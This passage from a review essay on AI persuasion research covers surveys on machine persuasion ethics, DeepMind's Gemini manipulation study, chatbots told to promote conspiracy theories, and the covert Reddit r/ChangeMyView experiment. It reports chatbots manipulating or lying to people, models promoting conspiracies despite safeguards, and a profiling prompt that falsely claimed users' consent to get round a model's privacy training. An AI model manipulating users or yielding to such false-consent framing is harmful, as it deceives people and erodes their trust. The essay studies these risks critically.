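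The emotional messages gave Alex the same true information as the plain argument. Adding one sentence about becoming a hero lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points, and adding one about guilt lowered it by 33. This suggests that the students objected to the emotional pressure itself. But Guerini and colleagues tried only one kind of positive appeal and one kind of negative, both about how Alex would feel or look afterwards. An appeal to compassion for the five people might have been more acceptable.

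The percentages also mix opinions about the message with opinions about the act it urges. A student who thinks it is wrong to push a man off a bridge will probably reject any message that urges it, however honest. So the 57% figure doesn't mean that 43% of people object to rational argument. The differences between messages are more informative than the percentages themselves, because every message urged the same act.

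### Why lying scored as well as argument

In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), Stock, Guerini and Pianesi suggest that participants' judgments depended on who would bear the responsibility. If Alex believes that nobody will die, he isn't choosing to kill anyone, and the liar takes on the blame for the death. The guilt message puts the responsibility on Alex by telling him that five deaths will be on his conscience. This explanation fits the results, but the team didn't test it by asking participants whom they would blame.

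In the emergency, lives are also at stake, there are only seconds to act, and the persuader gains nothing personally. These are common excuses for lying, and many people who normally object to it would make an exception here.

The students also disagreed about argument and lying, even though the averages for the two were similar. Guerini and colleagues analysed which answers tended to go together and found that some students were more willing than others to accept persuasion of any kind. Beyond that, the students differed in whether they leaned towards accepting the lies or the arguments. The similar averages therefore don't show that a typical student saw no moral difference between the two.

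Stock and colleagues then ran a similar study with 237 people in the United States, recruited online. The ranking of messages was much the same, and lying again scored well. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by their answers. About 33% saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral about persuasion in general but fairly accepting of lies, and 29% were favourable to persuasion and preferred plain argument.

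The team also asked about machine persuasion in general, and 81% of respondents called it morally unacceptable. This general dislike did not predict how people judged the particular cases. Stock and colleagues call it a prejudice and conclude that it plays no role in how people assess real persuasive systems.

That conclusion goes too far because the participants judged imaginary emergencies rather than real systems. Someone can consistently oppose persuasive machines in daily life and still allow one to shout instructions when people are about to die. The comparison was also weak, since only about 45 of the 237 participants did not share the general dislike.

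Stock and colleagues hope that future systems will choose their tactics partly by each listener's moral attitudes. For example, a system could use argument with a doctor who finds emotional appeals improper. But a system could also use this method to find people who tolerate lying and lie to them, even though accepting lies told to someone else is not the same as agreeing to be lied to.

### Later surveys about politics and other uses

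In more recent research, people do judge machines more harshly than humans. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named an issue they cared about and then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

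Participants rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 7. An aim to persuade lowered the rating by 0.50 points in the US and 0.57 in the UK. Using a chatbot lowered it by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK. Each effect is about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

People seemed to dislike the aim to persuade and the use of a chatbot for different reasons. The aim to persuade made them feel much more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to form their own opinions, while using a chatbot increased that feeling only slightly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people dislike the chatbot because they see a machine as the wrong kind of speaker for politics. The two researchers had expected a persuasive chatbot to be worse than the two effects added together, but found no sign of this. Using a chatbot had no detectable effect on people's willingness to take part in a conversation.

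This study had many more participants than the trolley study, which may be why it found a difference between humans and machines and the trolley study did not. Another possible reason is that its participants were judging an attempt to change their own political views, whereas the students in the trolley study were judging advice to a stranger in an emergency, when people might welcome advice from any source.

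People's acceptance may also depend on whether the machine advises or decides. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports, from nine studies, that people dislike machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turn out well. In the trolley study, the machine gave advice but a human made the decision.

Lying also looks much less acceptable outside an emergency. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 US adults rate a selection of 100 uses of AI, again from 1 to 7. They also marked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Among uses by organisations, ratings were about 0.23 points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of participants who called the use dishonest, when the other qualities were equal.

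Relying on AI to decide how to vote scored only 2.11. Allowing AI to design and run experiments on people without human supervision scored 2.09, although people may have objected to the lack of supervision more than to the experiments. That item is the closest these surveys come to asking about covert studies of persuasion. The covert Reddit experiment provides more direct evidence. It ended after users, moderators and the site's administrators objected, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

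Opinion polls show similar discomfort with AI advice on voting, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73% of US adult citizens said that public AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8% said they should. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked Americans how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were not comfortable, but 48% of people aged 30 to 49 were, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. Some people may object to a chatbot that tells everyone how to vote but not to one that they consult themselves.

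Answers can also depend on who will use the system. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that 200 US adults were much more willing to support such agents for other people than to use them personally. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern for self-driving cars. More people wanted other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians than wanted their own car to do so. A survey that asks only whether a persuasive chatbot should exist may therefore overstate how many people would accept being its target.

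### Judging persuasion after experiencing it

Surveys with imagined scenarios are good for finding out which features people object to, because researchers can change one feature at a time. But they can't show how people feel after being persuaded. In the trolley study, for example, pushing a man off a bridge and then learning that the voice had lied were both hypothetical. Yu and colleagues also warn that people's stated preferences often don't match what they do.

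In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 UK adults for their opinion after they had talked to a chatbot that actually tried to persuade them. The chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for a policy and was instructed to hide its goal. One group received no notice about the chatbot, a second saw a label saying it was AI, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's aim and instructions.

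Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people given no notice, 13.1 among those shown the AI label and 6.3 among those shown the full disclosure. People who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the label, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The label alone did not make people view the campaign more negatively. At least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to AI, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that people dislike campaign chatbots.

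The experiment shows a problem with relying on users' reactions. People answering a survey know what tactic they are judging, but the target of a hidden tactic may not know there is anything to object to. So a company that receives few complaints about its persuasive chatbot can't conclude that customers accept the chatbot's tactics.

A chatbot may change people's moral standards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim. The study was small, but it suggests that a company could make its methods more acceptable to users by having a chatbot argue for them. Higher ratings obtained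 this way would be poor evidence that the methods are right.

People who know about deception and disapprove of it may still not punish those responsible. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. Participants saw deceptive uses of AI, such as faked videos of candidates, as violations of campaign norms. Yet they did not think significantly less of a party that used AI deceptively, even when they supported its opponents. Instead, they became more supportive of strict AI regulation, including a ban on AI development. A party could therefore gain from deception while the whole AI industry faced demands for tighter rules.

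### From what people accept to what is permissible

Public acceptance still matters. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that people can refuse to use a machine if they disapprove of its ethics. A designer who ignores their views may build something that nobody uses, although people can't refuse a tactic they don't know about. Surveys also show what people expect from a system, and therefore what they would regard as a betrayal.

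Even well-informed acceptance by a majority doesn't make an act right. If 55% of a retailer's customers said they didn't mind false deadlines, the other 45% would still not have agreed to them. Consent to deception has to come from the person being deceived, which is why researchers ask each volunteer rather than relying on a poll of the public.

The 55% figure is also specific to its setting. It averages three emergencies, and in the footbridge version only 40% accepted the lie. The students knew that the lie would save lives, while a company usually has to guess whether its deception will help anyone. The retailer also profits from the sale and has time to tell the truth.

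A policy of lying also does harm that a single lie in a thought experiment doesn't. If passengers learned that emergency announcements in stations are sometimes deliberately false, some would ignore a true one. Users who caught a released chatbot lying would likewise have reason to doubt its honest advice.

Stock and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary life. A system is meant to persuade someone to take polluting waste to a distant disposal site but has no convincing argument for the trip. It could lie about a fine, or honestly argue for the less effective option of labelling the waste and leaving it in the building's collection area. Stock and colleagues leave open which is better. The honest option is easier to defend in a product, because the resident can examine the reasons and the company can look for better arguments for the longer trip without putting anyone's life at immediate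 risk.

Surveys give designers better grounds for avoiding a tactic than for using it. The students rejected the guilt message in about three-quarters of their answers, even though it might have saved five lives, so a retailer should expect at least as much objection to a chatbot that uses guilt to sell a backup plan.

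## Laboratory experiments that mislead or manipulate consenting participants

Surveys can show which tactics people object to, but not whether those tactics work. To find that out, researchers pay volunteers to talk to chatbots instructed to frighten, pressure or lie to them. Google DeepMind published a large study of this kind in 2026. A group based mainly at North American universities published another, in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories.

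### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They ran nine experiments on decisions about public policy, money and health. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then answered again.

About a third of the participants learned about the topic from flip cards that favoured one side. The others were split into two groups and chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both groups, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In one group, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Because the cards were one-sided too, the comparison shows what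 a chatbot adds to slanted reading material, not how it compares with balanced information.

In the US policy task, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. They could then offer to sign a petition and give up some or all of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky, and could then stake an extra $1 on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but more likely to cause side effects, and could trade part of their bonus for a trial supply.

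Participants in the policy task had to stay in their browser window so that they couldn't look up the campaign group. This protected the experiment, but it also kept them from checking claims elsewhere, which is an ordinary defence against manipulation.

The team used a language model to check every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an out-group. The model detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the chatbot to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal.

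The 8.8% figure matters most for ordinary products, because a retailer could tell its chatbot to sell more backup plans, forbid it to lie and still release one that frightens customers. The exact percentages are uncertain. The checking model labelled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of the examples that the team had chosen for their difficulty.

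More manipulation often didn't mean more success, as these percentages, worked out from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, show:

| Task and outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot given only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
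| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching sides count only people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or chatbot favoured.

In the policy and finance tasks, the two chat groups switched sides at similar rates, and the small differences could be due to chance. In the health task, asking the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share who switched from 41% to 55%. In the finance task, it also strengthened the preference of 49% of the people who already leaned towards the fund the chatbot was promoting, compared with 42% when the chatbot had only a goal. Manipulation can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, but the number of manipulative replies is a poor predictor of how many people will change their minds.

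Some tactics may backfire. Policy conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the researchers asked for manipulation, 55% of the people who began on the other side switched in the health task, compared with 49% in the policy task. The chatbot's effect on health looked weak partly because the health flip cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive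 and less knowledgeable, possibly because Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more willing to act or pay in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested a chatbot only on Americans and measured only their opinions could miss both differences.

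### Small stand-ins for real harm

Akbulut and colleagues, citing the Belmont Report, considered it indefensible to cause real harm in research on people, so they measured small stand-ins for it. Giving up a dollar for an invented campaign group stands in for losing savings to a fraud, and preferring an invented supplement stands in for taking a harmful one. They also argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, so a small effect is worth measuring for its own sake.

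The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ethical experiment can't produce harm on that scale, however well it is designed, so it has to use milder stand-ins. These could make people seem either more or less easily manipulated than they are outside the laboratory. Volunteers may risk a small bonus more readily than their savings, but someone who is in debt or in pain has more reason to believe a false promise.

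After the tasks, participants watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. The quiz is an improvement on a page of text that people can skip. It can show that participants understood what the researchers had done, but not that their opinion of the policy returned to what it was before the study.

DeepMind's research ethics board supervised the study. Independent academics chair the board, which gives outsiders some influence over how the company treats volunteers. But the board belongs to DeepMind, which also builds the model and decides when to release it. The board's approval shows only that it found the experiment acceptable, not that the model is safe to sell.

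The need to protect volunteers also limited the instructions that the team could give the chatbot. The researchers could test harsher instructions on simulated participants, played by a second language model. The chatbot used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people when the researchers told it to and in 22.3% when they gave it only a goal, more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. Simulations put nobody at risk, so the standards for challenge studies favour them where they work, but these results suggest that they can't yet replace volunteers for measuring how often a tactic will appear in real conversations.

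Some messages are too risky to send in a realistic setting, even to volunteers. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 workers judge AI-written phishing emails that mentioned the workers' own jobs and colleagues. The researchers showed the emails in a survey rather than sending them to real inboxes, to protect the workers, their colleagues and their employers.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

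The DeepMind team told one of its chatbots not to deceive, whereas Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) allowed chatbots to invent evidence. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that compared how well a chatbot could mislead people with how well it could correct them.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. Participants knew they were talking to AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology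 (MIT) judged the studies exempt.

The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o model:

| Chatbot | Participants | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

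In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. The first increase was 1.19 standard deviations, which is very large for persuasion research, but the researchers had kept only people in the middle of the scale, which narrowed the standard deviation to about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same shift would be an effect of about 0.5. The change in points is therefore the better measure here, and it applies only to people who had not made up their minds.

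The second result surprised the team. OpenAI had trained the standard model to refuse harmful requests, yet it tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version with its safeguards removed. Relying on those safeguards without testing them would have been a mistake.

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds and left its power to debunk almost unchanged. Its power to mislead fell partly because it no longer argued for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Sometimes it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

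Even so, a chatbot that made few false claims raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This is a problem for any rule that bans only false statements, since a fact-checker could approve each sentence of a misleading conversation. The result also supports defining manipulation more broadly than lying.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. The difference suggests that developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions but don't always do so. These results can also go out of date quickly. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 while the researchers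 were still collecting data.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would spread what they had come to believe. Asking participants to post conspiracy theories online would have exposed other people to the theories, so participants instead wrote mock posts and said how likely they would be to share them. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking chat, but rose by only about 4 to 9 points after a chat promoting the theory with the three models that complied. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although saying you would share a post is easier than sharing it.

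In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the honest one's and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose more after the misleading chat. This is understandable, since the misleading chatbot agreed with an idea they found partly believable, while the honest one challenged it. High satisfaction scores should therefore reassure a company no more than a lack of complaints does.

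### Whether debriefing undoes the deception

Everyone who talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory went through a two-stage debriefing afterward. First they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

In the first experiment, the debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially unsure whether the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99% after the misleading chat, then fell to 10% after the debriefing.

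Costello and colleagues found good evidence that a thorough debriefing can immediately reverse a false belief. They took their last measurement right after the debriefing, so their results can't show whether the correction lasted. Participants had also just read that the AI had probably misled them, and may have given the answer they thought was expected.

The debriefing may also have left some effects uncorrected. The misleading chats in the first experiment increased participants' trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The second chatbot rebutted only what the first had said, and the researchers measured these two effects before the debriefing but not after it. A participant could therefore have left with an accurate view of aircraft trails but slightly more belief in another conspiracy theory.

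Researchers could fill these gaps without leaving anyone misinformed. They could repeat all the questions after the debriefing and contact participants again a month later. They could also test whether the written notice alone is enough by measuring belief after the notice and again after the corrective chat. This matters because most studies don't include such a chat.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out that most guidance on debriefing deals with fixed material, such as a single misleading article. A chatbot responds to what each participant says and can build on it over many replies, so a standard correction may not address the argument that persuaded them. Costello and colleagues' corrective chat is a good solution, though like any debriefing, it works less well when the chatbot misled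 people with true statements.

### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Chatbots can also mislead people without being told to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the chatbots made.

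The team tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, reward modelling, they trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, they trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had been especially persuasive.

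Reward modelling made the open models tested 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion. So training of this kind doesn't always make a chatbot less truthful, but the method that increased persuasion did.

Reward modelling reduced accuracy slightly, but other changes reduced it more. The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

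False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims, true or false, predicted how persuasive a model was. When a chatbot produces as many claims as possible, it apparently runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

This result can occur without anyone intending it. A retailer that keeps the chatbot replies that produce the most sales is using a crude form of reward modelling, so its chatbot could become less accurate unless someone also checks the facts. The researchers noticed the loss of accuracy only because they measured it alongside persuasion.

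### AI against expert human persuaders

A common reply to worries about persuasive AI is that people have always had to deal with skilled salespeople and politicians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compares AI with such people, using 18,978 conversations in which humans or chatbots tried to persuade 6,923 people. The chatbots had instructions to persuade with information, not to lie.

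In the first experiment, AI shifted opinions on British policy issues by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public did. It beat the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6 points. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

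The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Normally the AI sent almost 300 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

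In the last experiment, 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children competed with AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The donations were real, unlike those in the DeepMind study.

People could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information, which is the result most relevant to consent. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A person who receives dozens of claims in 14 minutes has little chance to scrutinize them, as rational persuasion requires, even if nobody meant to overwhelm anyone.

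The participants agreed to take part, but the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. This made the comparison between the two fair, but the result may not apply exactly to a product that tells users they are talking to a machine.

In September 2026, the team contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was no detectable effect on new donations. One short conversation therefore does much less lasting damage than its immediate effect suggests. The follow-up makes it more important to learn how long the effects of a debriefing last. If a correction fades faster than the false belief it corrected, some of that belief could return after the participant leaves the study.

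Although the effect fades, each new conversation might renew it in someone who talks to a chatbot every day, or that person might get used to the chatbot's arguments and discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Whether the findings help manipulators

The dual-use objection is that research on how well manipulation works helps manipulators as well as those trying to protect people from them. In 2025, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues showed that reward modelling could make a small free model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. People can run such a model on a laptop, outside any company's safeguards.

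The Common Rule tells American ethics boards not to weigh how people might later apply a study's findings, so someone else has to decide what to publish, and research teams have made different choices. Google DeepMind released all the materials that others need to repeat its study. Costello and colleagues put conversations online for anyone to browse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the June 2026 study, published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts that show how far each person changed their mind could help someone train a persuasive model.

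The institute's distinction is sensible. A general finding, such as that conversations full of facts persuade people, is little help to a manipulator who can discover it by trying a few instructions. Records of which replies changed which minds are much harder to get. The 2025 team needed 56,283 conversations to train its reward model, and paid people to give their opinions before and after each one. Withholding such records restrains a large company less, because it can collect its own by recording what customers buy.

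Keeping all the research secret would not remove the danger, because manipulators can experiment without permission. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models would almost always try to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial ideas when asked. It also warns that terrorist groups or political actors could use such models cheaply on a large scale.

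Secrecy would also have hidden problems that developers can fix. Without these experiments, fewer people would know that a chatbot with an innocent-looking goal sometimes plays on fear, that OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories, or that training for persuasion can make a model less accurate. Manipulators gain little from learning these things. The case for publishing is weaker when a study's main result is a better persuasion technique. A team that finds one should at least test a defence against it before publishing, as Costello and colleagues did with their instruction to use only accurate claims.

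### What randomised trials leave out

All these studies randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups' averages. Wardle and colleagues accept that this is a good way to find out whether a chatbot changed people's minds, but argue that it isn't enough to explain how. They say it treats persuasion as something a message does to a person and leaves out how the person understands the speaker.

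They base this partly on their own reading of transcripts from a 2024 study by Costello and others, in which a chatbot tried to talk believers out of conspiracy theories. Some participants thought the chatbot was gullible, and one told the chatbot that it believed anything written down. Others believed that liberals had programmed it. Two people who read the same arguments may therefore imagine quite different speakers, and averaging their responses hides this difference.

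Wardle and colleagues also doubt that researchers control what they are testing. In the 2024 study, the chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and the text was different for each participant. If the chatbot succeeds, it is hard to know which part of the text was responsible.

That criticism limits what a trial can explain, but random assignment still gives a fair estimate of what happens when someone gives a particular model a particular instruction, which is what a company needs to know before releasing the model. The criticism is more serious when researchers claim to have found the cause of an effect. Akbulut and colleagues' finding about fear and guilt is an example, since they didn't randomly assign those tactics to conversations.

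Averages can also hide harm to individual participants. Some people in the 2024 study were furious, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that an unwanted attempt at persuasion could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken, or leave someone distrustful of all chatbots. They note that the evidence for such backfire effects is contested, and angry messages don't prove that anyone's beliefs grew stronger. But a debriefing that only corrects false claims would not help these people, who had already rejected the chatbot's claims. Researchers could ask them a few weeks later how they feel about the experience.

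Transcripts are valuable for this kind of analysis, but they can also expose participants, who may mention an illness, a political view or a family quarrel that readers recognise even without a name. The 2024 team removed personal information before publishing its transcripts, but Wardle and colleagues say this isn't standard practice. They suggest giving different groups of researchers different levels of access. That would also help with the dual-use problem, since scholars could study the conversations without the public being able to train models on them.

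The largest omission from these experiments is persuasion within established relationships. Participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, usually about a topic the researchers supplied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a friend or a doctor might persuade people better than the strangers in their study did. The same could be true of a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year, but no ethics board should let researchers spend a year building a lonely person's trust in order to betray it.

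King writes that behaviour in DeepMind's laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors", and that the company is exploring how to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs ethically. It will have to be more cautious in those tests than it was with invented supplements. A participant who learns that a supplement doesn't exist has little reason to think about it again, but someone a chatbot has led to doubt their religion or marriage may still doubt it after the debriefing.

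## The secret Reddit experiment of 2024 and 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit with almost four million members. They wanted to measure how well AI persuades people who are arguing for their own reasons and don't know that anyone is studying them. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers also broke the forum's rules, which an ethics committee at the University of Zurich had advised them to follow.

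On r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a reply leads the user to reconsider, they can award its author a "delta". These awards gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers explained their reasons in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an abstract they circulated anonymously and never formally published. They argued that earlier studies had tested AI in artificial settings, often on paid participants who knew they were being observed, so nobody could tell how far the results applied to ordinary life.

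Their software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. It randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** The models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** The models also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views.
- **Community-aligned:** A version of GPT-4o, trained on past comments that had won deltas, wrote in the forum's usual style.

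For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. The comment went up after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, which kept the accounts from replying faster than a person could.

Another language model produced the personal profiles from each poster's last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which were to look for clues such as regional slang, mentions of a first job and hints about time zones. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so the model should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

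Developers train many models to be wary of profiling strangers, and the false statement was probably meant to get around that training. The statement also makes it hard to believe that the researchers had overlooked consent.

### Invented lives

Many comments relied on invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy posed as a former surrogate mother.

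In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the experiment's comments. According to its labels, 67.2% either referred to the identity of the person addressed or claimed an identity for the writer, with 42.9% doing the latter, and 64.7% claimed authority from direct personal experience. All these claims of personal experience were false, because a chatbot has none.

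The 67.2% figure is less sinister than it sounds, because the model applied the label broadly. It labeled one comment as targeting an identity for mentioning teenagers, and another for mentioning Americans and Europeans. The figures for claimed identities and experiences are better evidence of deception, although they also depend on the model's labels. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

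They also compared the comments with earlier research on human arguments from the same forum. Nearly all the AI comments made some claim to authority, whereas most human comments made none. The human and AI comments came from different discussions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bots, which had no life experience, appealed to it more often than people did.

### What the results can support

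The researchers reported these success rates:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The most reliable comparison is between the personalised and generic comments, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random and used the same mix of models for both. Personalisation relied on profiling people, the most intrusive part of the method, but it raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

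The community-aligned comments did about half as well as the others, but they all came from GPT-4o, while the other two conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The gap could therefore reflect the choice of model as well as the training.

The comparison with people is weaker still, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. Each AI comment was also the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes people who replied in a hurry. The researchers partly addressed these problems by comparing the bots with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised AI comments had a higher success rate than those of about 99% of these users, and of 98% of those who had also won at least 30 deltas.

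Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that later disappeared. If some users deleted their posts because the bots' replies annoyed them, the analysis left out those failures.

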